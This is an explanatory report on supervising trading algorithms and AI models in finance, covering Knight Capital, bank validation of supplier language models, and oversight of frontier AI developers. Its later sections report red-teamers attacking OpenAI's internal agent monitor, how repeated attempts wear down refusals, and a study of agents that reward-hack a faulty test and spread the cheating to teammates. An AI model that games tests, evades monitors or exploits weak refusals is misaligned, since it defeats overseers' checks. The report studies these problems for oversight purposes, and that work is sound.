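When the throttle trips, the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. ESMA expects firms to set up such limits as hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own. It also recommends soft blocks, which warn a trader that an order is close to a limit.

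While an algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor it, and alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have what the regulation calls kill functionality, the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. To cancel orders selectively, it must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one.

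Each year the firm assesses itself against the rules, and senior management approves the resulting validation report. The firm also tests whether its systems can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

RTS 6 comes closest to requiring an explanation in its rule on compliance staff, who must have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate. They must also be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details.

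### The US market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the rule as it stood that year. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether a person or a program decides on the orders. Brokers need controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the whole firm. They also need controls that catch duplicate orders and orders with an implausible price or size.

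The American rule is less detailed than the European one. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks and leaves most of the design to the broker. But it makes the chief executive answerable by requiring them to certify every year that the controls comply.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges. A function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

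In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

The SEC describes what happened on the morning of 1 August:

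1. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
2. After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
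3. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and no automatic control connected the account to the router.
4. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and by then 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

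Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably not have caught them. A limit on the total would have. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents on each dollar of these positions, which gives a rough idea of what faster controls could have saved:

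| How the router stops | Positions by then | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, at the $2 million limit | $2 million | $140,000 |
| An alert appears after five seconds and someone stops the router two minutes later | $308 million | $21 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Human monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for an automatic limit, even when people react quickly. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to catch algorithms stuck in a loop.

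### Would an explanation have prevented it?

People could understand everything in Knight's router. An accurate explanation of the new code would have revealed no fault, because the code worked on every server that had it. Knight was wrong about which code was running on the eighth server, and an explanation of how the new code made decisions could not have corrected that mistake.

An hour and a half before trading began, Knight received part of an explanation in emails that named both the router and Power Peg. Nobody at the firm had the job of reading them, and the SEC thought that a procedure for dealing with these messages could have prevented the failure.

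After the market opened, the engineers misdiagnosed the problem and made it worse by acting on that diagnosis. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The SEC named other measures that could have helped, such as checking the installation a second time and comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Neither requires anyone to explain an order. In 2005, an engineer who understood how the router's parts depended on each other might have realised that moving the counter would break Power Peg. With a rule to retest old code after any such change, the firm would have found the fault without that understanding.

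Before the failure, Knight's compliance staff had also listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but they had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. A European firm's yearly self-assessment could go wrong in the same way if the firm checks its existing controls without looking for missing ones.

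### Machine learning in trading

In 2024, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are securities regulators, collected evidence on the use of AI. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), 63% of the regulators and self-regulatory bodies that responded had seen brokers use AI in algorithmic trading. In a separate survey of 184 firms and other market organisations, only 7.6%, or about 14, reported using AI for algorithmic trading or market making, or expecting to do so soon. Both figures can be right because a regulator could report a use after seeing it at a single firm.

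IOSCO notes that complex models can be too slow to use where speed matters most. A firm can get around this by having a machine learning model produce a signal that simpler, faster software turns into orders. ESMA has seen firms do this, often without a person in between, and tells them to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits.

Suppose a model's signal normally lies between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies it by 10,000 to get the number of shares to order. If the model fails and returns 40, the software will try to buy 400,000 shares. A hard block on orders above 10,000 shares stops this order, even if nobody knows why the model failed.

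RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA wants national supervisors to check how firms consider AI in their yearly self-assessments. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting a model after retraining it and, like bank supervisors, warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change. The AI Act does not currently classify AI used for trading as high-risk, but the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

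ESMA also concludes from the rule on compliance staff that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This goes further than the rule itself, because a compliance officer can have a general understanding of a model without being able to say why it made a particular trade. The officer might know what the model trades, what data it uses, when it tends to fail and which limits apply. ESMA does not say what kind of explanation would satisfy it, and the briefing isn't binding.

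IOSCO followed its survey with a set of supervisory tools in May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), the tools are non-binding and cover AI from traditional machine learning to agents. Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* reports that IOSCO lists explainability as an emerging risk, alongside hallucination, autonomy and loss of control. The toolkit also includes measures regulators can use to track how firms adopt AI.

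### Investment advice is a different problem

In IOSCO's survey, 60% of the regulators and self-regulatory bodies had seen asset managers use AI for robo-advice (automated investment advice) or asset management. Some managers use language tools to interpret the preferences that clients describe in questionnaires or to a chatbot.

Order limits offer these clients little protection. If a client writes that she will need her €20,000 for a house deposit next year, and the software misreads this as a long-term goal, it may put 80% of the money into shares. The €16,000 order has a normal price and size, so it passes every control in the earlier table. She may discover the mistake only when share prices fall. An explanation such as "you told us you would not need this money for ten years" would let her correct it at once. Advice is closer to lending than to trading in this respect, because the harm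 depends on the person's circumstances and can take months to appear.

### What supervisors found in firms

After a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, ESMA and national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had them, but ESMA found that firms set up and governed them in ways that were "often divergent and not always robust".

The British results were somewhat better. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money, and all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them at an internal gateway, so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

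The FCA found that some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had little technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the algorithms' trading. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that two firms had to give attestations, which the FCA uses to make sure firms carry out improvements.

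The FCA did not discuss AI in the review, but the pattern matters for opaque models. A firm can have good limits and still lack anyone outside the trading team who understands the algorithm well enough to question it. The limits will restrict the damage from many errors, but they will not show whether the strategy itself is improper.

### Why limits suit trading

Trading errors usually show up quickly in the orders, positions and losses that a firm already tracks. The firm can set limits beforehand because it knows how much it normally trades and how much it can afford to lose. All its orders also pass through systems where it can block them.

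Stopping is usually safe as well, since a firm that stops trading mostly misses profits, but it can cause losses if the algorithm is partway through a set of trades. For example, an algorithm might buy €50 million of shares and be about to sell futures to protect against a fall in the market. If someone stops it before it sells the futures and the market drops by 2%, the firm loses €1 million. At Knight, cancelling the unexecuted orders would not have undone the billions of dollars of share trades the firm had already made. RTS 6 therefore also requires a plan for managing orders and positions after a shutdown, and firms must be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

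### What one firm's limits miss

Each firm sets its limits to suit its own business, so those limits do not cap the firms' combined trading. For example, 20 firms might train similar models on the same price history, and each might have a limit of €50 million a day on sales of one company's shares. If bad news leads each model to sell €30 million of those shares within a minute, every firm is well inside its limit, but the market has to absorb €600 million. Exchanges can pause trading when prices move too far, but only after the fall has begun.

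Ordinary testing on historical prices may not reveal this danger, because the other 19 models were not trading when those prices were set. Explaining each model separately would not reveal it either, since selling on bad news is sensible for any one of them. A supervisor could look for it by giving all the firms' algorithms the same simulated news and adding up their orders.

Limits also cannot separate honest orders from manipulative ones. An algorithm that cancels most of its orders may be adjusting to new prices, or it may be creating a false impression of demand. RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation and investigate suspicious trading, where the reason for an order does matter. The FCA found that some firms looked for improper conduct mostly after trading and should also have considered it during testing.

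Learned collusion would be even harder to detect. Suppose two market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell a share, each earn 2 cents a share on a million shares a day, or $20,000. If one cuts its margin to 1.5 cents, it wins all two million shares and earns $30,000 that day. The next day its rival matches the cut, and each then earns only $15,000 a day, so the first firm has lost its extra $10,000 after two days at the matched margin. Two algorithms that learn by trial and error which margin earns the most over several weeks could therefore both settle on 2 cents, even if nobody programmed them to cooperate and they never exchanged a message. Investors would pay $10,000 a day more than if both firms charged 1.5 cents.

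None of these orders would break a limit, and neither firm would think to switch off a profitable algorithm. A list of the inputs that drive each algorithm might show that it responds to its rival's prices, but honest market makers do that too. A supervisor could learn more by simulating a rival that cuts its margin and checking whether the algorithm keeps competing, or matches the cut only until the rival reverses it and then raises its own margin again.

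## Language models bought from outside suppliers

Some of the trading firms that the FCA reviewed knew little about how suppliers had developed the algorithms they used. Nearly every bank that uses a large language model is in the same position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial firms generally have neither the money nor the computing power to build such models. Instead, they pay a frontier AI developer for access to one, or buy a finished product from a software company that pays for that access.

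Part of the difficulty is that a supplier may refuse to reveal how it trained its model or on what data. A bank with enough bargaining power can sometimes get this information through a contract, but even the supplier doesn't fully understand the model. A language model has billions of parameters, and even when a developer publishes all of them, outsiders struggle to predict what the model will do. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced only some of the steps by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku turns a prompt into an answer. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem, because its stated reasoning may not be how it reached that answer.

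Half of the respondents to a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the use of third-party models. Such firms need to watch their models' results closely, but in the 2026 edition of the survey, only about half of the firms that answered in full reported ongoing monitoring. A supervisor should not assume that the firms that monitor are the ones with partial understanding, though they may be.

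### May a bank use a model that it does not fully understand?

| | Answer | If the supplier will not explain the model |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No | The bank must not treat the model as fit for purpose |
| Japan | Yes | Validators work from the best available information |
| United States | Yes | The usual principles apply, with more weight on monitoring and outcomes. The guidance excludes generative AI |
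| Canada | Yes, if review and monitoring match the risk | The bank must still obtain adequate documentation |
| Singapore | Depends on the risk | The bank remains accountable for the supplier's AI |

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) lets banks use outside firms to help design, implement and manage models, but holds the banks responsible for all modelling decisions. Under its 2022 standards, a bank that does not fully understand a supplier's model must not consider it fit for purpose. This rule gives banks a strong argument in negotiations, since a supplier that hides how its model works loses the sale. The rule is workable for a simple credit score, because the supplier can hand over the inputs and weights.

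Read literally, however, the rule excludes every large language model, because nobody has the understanding it requires. A bank that wants to use one anyway has to claim that understanding. A supervisor learns less by accepting the claim than by letting the bank admit what it doesn't know.

Japan's Financial Services Agency conceded in 2021 that validators may have to rely on the best information they can get. This lets banks be open about the gaps, but it is lenient towards secretive suppliers, because validators have less to check when a supplier discloses nothing than when it documents its tests.

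The US agencies also allow third-party models but adjust how banks validate them. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2011 guidance said banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for these models. The 2026 guidance still applies its principles to purchased models and points banks to monitoring and outcomes analysis, but it does not cover purchased language models.

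### Canada: no allowance for unwilling suppliers

While OSFI was revising Guideline E-23, respondents asked for several concessions on third-party models. In its published answers, OSFI refused most of them. Respondents proposed lighter requirements for development and heavier ones for review, because a buyer has no control over how the supplier builds a model. OSFI did not reduce its expectations. It also made no allowance for suppliers that refuse to share documentation, and left each institution responsible for getting enough. When a supplier's product relies on another company's language model, the review should include that model.

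Respondents also wanted permission to validate suppliers' updates after they had gone live. OSFI granted no grace period, but an institution may adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

OSFI is more flexible about the final decision. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach. An approver can accept known weaknesses even without controls to offset them, if the people responsible for the model provide a justification. OSFI does not say what justification is sufficient, so a bank might try to argue from the model's usefulness alone.

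*OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), an article by the Canadian law firm Torys, warns that many AI suppliers may lack the governance, validation and reporting that the guideline calls for. A large bank may be able to negotiate for these, but a small insurer that signs up on a developer's website will usually have to accept the standard terms or do without the model.

Respondents asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left each institution to set the risk rating based on how it uses the model. One language model may therefore need several ratings. A bad summary of a staff meeting does little harm, but one of a loan file could lead an officer to approve or refuse the wrong loan.

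### Singapore: every form of AI, in two phases

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its final guidelines on AI on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Tan (2026), *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. These technologies include generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

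CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed, operates or provides it. The draft guidelines would have required firms to request evidence that their suppliers' AI controls were consistent with the risk, according to Verdantix's *Singapore authorities consider stepping up AI risk oversight in the financial industry*. Such evidence would help a bank judge how carefully a supplier works, but the bank would still have to find out how the model performs on its own customers' files.

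The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability apply a year later. During that year, a bank will be accountable for a supplier's model, but the guidelines will not yet expect it to have all the controls that would reveal a fault. Banks can start earlier with a toolkit that MAS developed with a consortium of 24 organisations and published in March 2026. The toolkit includes case studies from participating institutions, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Tan reports that MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

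### What a supplier's documentation can tell a bank

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI includes a form that lists the information they should document and share. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this eases the problem somewhat. The AI Act also requires developers to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. If a bank buys a finished product, the developer owes this information to the software company that built the product, and the bank has to get it from that company.

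Good documentation leaves the bank with plenty of work:

| What the bank wants to know | What documentation may offer | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model suit the task? | Intended and forbidden uses, limits on the length of text | Compare them with its own use |
| Has the model already seen the test questions? | Broad types and sources of training data | Test on confidential files that were never public |
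| How often does it make mistakes? | Average scores on public tests | Count the mistakes in its own files |
| Has the model changed? | A version number and release date | Rerun a fixed test regularly, in case the supplier changes something without announcing it |
| Why did one summary leave out a missed payment? | Usually nothing | Alter the file and see when the payment appears |

Some countries require an independent outside firm to validate a bank's models. Suppliers may be reluctant to explain a proprietary model to this firm, but the firm can still run most of these tests because they require access to the model but not to its parameters.

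### The BIS proposal

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest how supervisors could permit models that are hard to explain without giving up on explanation. They worry that a ban could stop banks and insurers from managing risks better and improving their services. Their proposal has five steps:

1. The bank sets a standard of explanation for each use. The standard is higher if customers or supervisors are likely to ask for reasons, or if a mistake would be costly.
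2. For critical decisions, the bank uses a model that people can read or, failing that, applies explanation tools. It may need several, since a single tool may not tell every audience what it needs to know.
3. Developers who choose a complex model justify it by showing how much it improves on simpler ones, in varied scenarios with substantially different inputs.
4. If the complex model still falls short of the standard, the supervisor can grant a waiver. The model's performance must be "unambiguously and significantly better", and the shortfall in explanation must be limited, considering the risk of the use.
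5. The bank compensates with safeguards. These include frequent repeatability tests (some by outsiders), monitoring of outputs, human oversight and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically. If a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank must be ready to stop using the model quickly.

The comparison in step 3 is a useful addition to the EBA's advice against needless complexity, because a model that outperforms others only on familiar data may fall behind them when conditions change. The waiver is harder to apply to language models, because it covers only a limited shortfall in explanation and theirs is very large. The paper concludes that this may restrict them to low-risk activities, where a bank would hardly need a waiver. The waiver fits boosted trees better, since validators can at least list their inputs and test each one. But the paper does not explain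 how to measure a shortfall, and a bank that wants a waiver has a strong incentive to call its shortfall small.

For models that set capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would restrict complex AI to certain types of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor. An output floor stops a bank's own models from reducing its capital requirement below a set share of what the standard risk weights would require. Under Basel III, that share is 72.5% once the rule is fully phased in. Suppose a bank's only loans are the €10 billion of mortgages in the earlier example. Its new model implied €261 million of capital, while standard risk weights would require €400 million. The Basel floor would raise the requirement to €290 million, and a stricter floor of, say, 85% would raise it to €340 million.

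A floor works even if nobody notices that the model is wrong, so it is the most dependable safeguard in the proposal. But it also applies if the model is right and the mortgages really are that safe, so the bank gets no benefit from showing this and has less reason to invest in a better model.

### Validating a model that summarises loan files

Suppose a bank pays for access to a language model that reads small-business loan files and writes a one-page summary of each for the loan officer. Two good summaries can differ, so the validators can't compare the model's output with a single right answer. Instead, they choose 400 old files, each containing one fact that should affect the loan decision, such as a missed payment or an expired guarantee, and check whether the model's summary reports that fact correctly. The figures in this example are invented.

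| Who or what writes the summary | Files in which the fact is missing or wrong |
|---|---|
| Language model | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Experienced staff | 14 of 400 (3.5%) |
| Software that searches for set phrases | 60 of 400 (15%) |

The language model clearly beats the phrase search, the simpler model that a supervisor would probably choose for comparison. Its lead of six files over the staff could be luck, because that gap has a standard deviation of about √22 = 4.7 if the staff and the model failed on different files. A bank that reports only the comparison with the phrase search overstates its case for a waiver. The model's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 4%.

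The validators then run the same files again. The model again fails on eight, but only three of them are the same as before. As a safeguard, the bank could summarise every file twice and have an employee check each file on which the summaries disagree. This would catch ten of the 13 files that went wrong at least once. It would miss the other three, because the model made the same mistake both times.

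An officer who reads only the summary cannot see what it left out, so human oversight is weaker here than it sounds. The bank therefore asks officers to read in full 20 of the 200 files they handle each week.

Three months later the supplier replaces the model without telling its customers. The new version fails on 6% of files, so the bank gets about 12 faulty summaries a week instead of four. The officers who read 20 files a week in full will find 1.2 errors on average, up from 0.4. It could take them months to be sure that anything has changed.

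A fixed test works much faster, and nobody has to understand either version of the model to run it. If the bank reruns its 400 old files every week, it should find about 24 errors after the update instead of eight. With an unchanged model, the number would vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 2.8, so the bank can set an alarm at 17 errors with little risk of a false alarm. The alarm will then go off in the first run after the update more than nine times out of ten.

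The same test can miss a more dangerous update. A new version might fail on only six of the 400 files, fewer than the old version, but those six could include all five files with an expired guarantee, which the old version always reported. Because the total number of errors fell, the test would raise no alarm, and officers would approve loans without knowing that the guarantees had lapsed. Validators can catch this by counting errors separately for each type of fact, provided that the 400 files include some with expired guarantees.

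Safeguards can substitute for understanding a model when the bank can easily check the model's answers and has tested the kind of case that later goes wrong. A loan summary is easy to check against the file, but the bank may learn that a long-term default forecast was wrong only after years of lending. For such forecasts, repeatability tests and circuit breakers are poor substitutes for knowing why the model should work, because they may not reveal a problem until losses have begun.

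### After the alarm

By the time the alarm goes off, the bank may have relied on an unvalidated model for a week. Under Guideline E-23, OSFI expects institutions to track version updates and review a model after any modification. A Canadian bank could keep using the new version while that review is pending only if its exceptions policy allowed it, for instance on files that an officer will read in full anyway.

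It would be better for the bank to prevent the problem through a contract that requires advance notice of updates and lets it keep the old version for, say, 60 days. The bank could then run both versions on the 400 files and switch when it was satisfied with the new one. If the supplier refuses these terms, the bank can at least run the test every day. In this example, the update adds eight faulty summaries a week, but fewer than two would accumulate between daily tests.

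The bank also needs a fallback for when the circuit breaker shuts off the model. A bank can keep a retired model of its own for this, but here the supplier runs the model and may already have withdrawn the old version. People would then have to write the summaries for the loan officers. At 45 minutes per file, 200 files a week take 150 hours, or the work of about four full-time employees. If the bank cut those jobs when it bought the model, the circuit breaker will stop the summaries and hold up the loan applications.

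## Which supervisory demands would work for frontier AI

A bank can catch a bad update to a language model by rerunning 400 old loan files through it every week, even if nobody at the bank understands the model. But the bank cannot see which stronger models the developer already uses internally, or what the developer's AI agents are allowed to do there. Someone has to ask the developer, and bank supervisors have long experience of asking firms about their models.

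They designed their demands for models with one purpose and results that arrive within a few years. A demand can carry over to frontier AI if it meets three conditions:

- It yields evidence even if nobody can give a full account of the model's inner workings.
- It does not depend on a long record of past outcomes. Developers replace their models within months, and the disasters people fear most have not happened.
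- Someone other than the developer can check the result.

Outside checks matter because a developer that underestimates its model's dangers profits until something goes wrong, as does a bank whose capital model underestimates risk. Back-testing would not work for frontier AI because it needs years of outcomes, but much of what supervisors ask for still would.

### A list of models and a rating for each use

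A developer's inventory should include unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, warns that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. For each unreleased model, the inventory should record when most employees got access, which tools and data its agents can reach, and which safeguards are switched on.

An outsider can test whether the list of models is complete by checking it against the developer's computing records, without examining the models themselves. If the listed models account for 92% of the hours that the developer's AI chips ran last month, something unlisted used the other 8%, and the developer has to say what it was. The outsider would have to see the records in confidence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish some information because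 it is commercially sensitive, and gives compute and training information as examples.

Banks rate a model largely by the decisions that depend on it. A frontier model has no fixed set of decisions, so the developer would have to rate each use separately. It might rate three uses of one model like this:

| Use | What the model can reach | Can staff undo a mistake? | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal notes | Documents that staff give it | Yes, they read the draft first | Standard tests |
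| Writing code for customers | The customer's files | Usually, from backups | Tests with the tools switched on, and sampling of logs |
| Editing the code that trains the next model | The training system | Perhaps not, if nobody notices before training ends | Outside review before use, and a log of every action |

An evaluator can check a model's system permissions to confirm what it can reach, but the model's abilities are harder to rate. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company's report of that name, Anthropic kept its rating for the risks of automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could not separate strong models from stronger ones. A developer should treat a saturated test as a reason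 for a higher rating until it has a harder test.

### Outside challenge: METR at Anthropic

Effective challenge takes expertise, independence and enough standing to force a change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recently came closer to providing it than outsiders usually can. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research.

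Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

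Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
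| The same score under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it treated employees' own estimates as very loose evidence. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A bank's validator similarly discounts the lending department's praise for its own scoring model. METR made these judgements without explaining how any of the models works.

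The public can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

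Redactions need not be this heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, apart from a few marked exceptions, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that report covered the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies, which reveals less to competitors than the rate of technical progress would.

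METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa writes that Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but didn't show how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

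In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about the February report, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the questions and their framing.

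The 2011 US guidance told examiners to look for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. Anthropic may be one such case. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and the timing alone doesn't show that METR's work was the cause. OpenAI is a clearer case. In a three-week exercise, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems. A bank examiner would normally return to check such fixes, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified them.

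Evaluators therefore lack standing more than skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. It has since placed six METR employees in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. To provide effective challenge in the banking sense, evaluators would need a right to the evidence, a right to check that the developer has fixed the problems they found, and someone to report to who can act on their findings.

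Reviewers' independence also needs checking. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the conflict. Frontier AI has few experts, so such conflicts will recur.

### Approval of material changes

For a developer, a material change could be a new model, a new tool, wider permissions, a weaker filter or a sharp increase in the number of agents working together. Each of these changes leaves records that an outsider can read.

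The outside evaluator must also know that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. A hash is a short string computed from all the model's parameters, and it changes if any parameter does. The evaluator can compare the hashes of the tested and running models without seeing the parameters. At Knight Capital, a similar comparison would have exposed the old code on the eighth server before the market opened. The evaluator would have to compute the running model's hash on the developer's servers, because the developer could otherwise send the tested model's hash instead.

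Banking supervisors' timetables would need to change. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, as much progress now happens during a two-month review as used to happen in four months. Approval at public release would also come too late for a model that staff have been using for months to build the next one. A compromise like the ECB's recent one might suit developers better. It lets banks use a changed capital model before inspection but withholds most of the capital saving. Similarly, a developer could start using a new model immediately with only the old one's permissions, and widen them after the review.

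### Repeatability: the same question sixteen times

Evaluators often give a model each test question once and report the average score, which doesn't show how consistent the model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers used six answers to each question to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each.

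| | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in 16 answers to a group | 100% |
| Right in all 16 answers to a group | 80.5% to 92.4%, on average 86% |

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular questions, and an evaluator can look for what those questions have in common. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers were to questions about seeing things in images.

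The 86% probably overstates how unreliable these models are in daily use, because the study included only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. A single person was right only 91% of the time on the original questions, and nobody asked people the same question four times. The models worked without tools and answered in one turn, so the study does not measure agents.

Consistency matters most where someone can keep trying. Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack 97% of the time. If attempts are independent, someone who asks 16 times has a 39% chance of getting help at least once. If the failures cluster in certain phrasings, most requests will never succeed, but an attacker who finds one weak phrasing can reuse it. A developer should therefore report how often a safeguard holds through a whole series of attempts, as well as the average per attempt. A supervisor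 would have to fix the number of attempts in the series so that developers cannot choose a flattering one.

Outsiders can check all of this with ordinary access to a model. Kelly and colleagues needed 3,264 answers from each model. They published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But they work for Google, they tested Google's models and its competitors', and a Google model graded the answers, so a supervisor would want its own private questions and grader.

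### Aggregate risk: agents that copy each other

British supervisors worry that ten bank models with the same flaw are riskier than ten separate ratings suggest. Agents that work together can also pass a flaw on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. A cheating agent wrote code just to get past the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, these were some of the results:

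| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256, no cheating neighbour | 2% |

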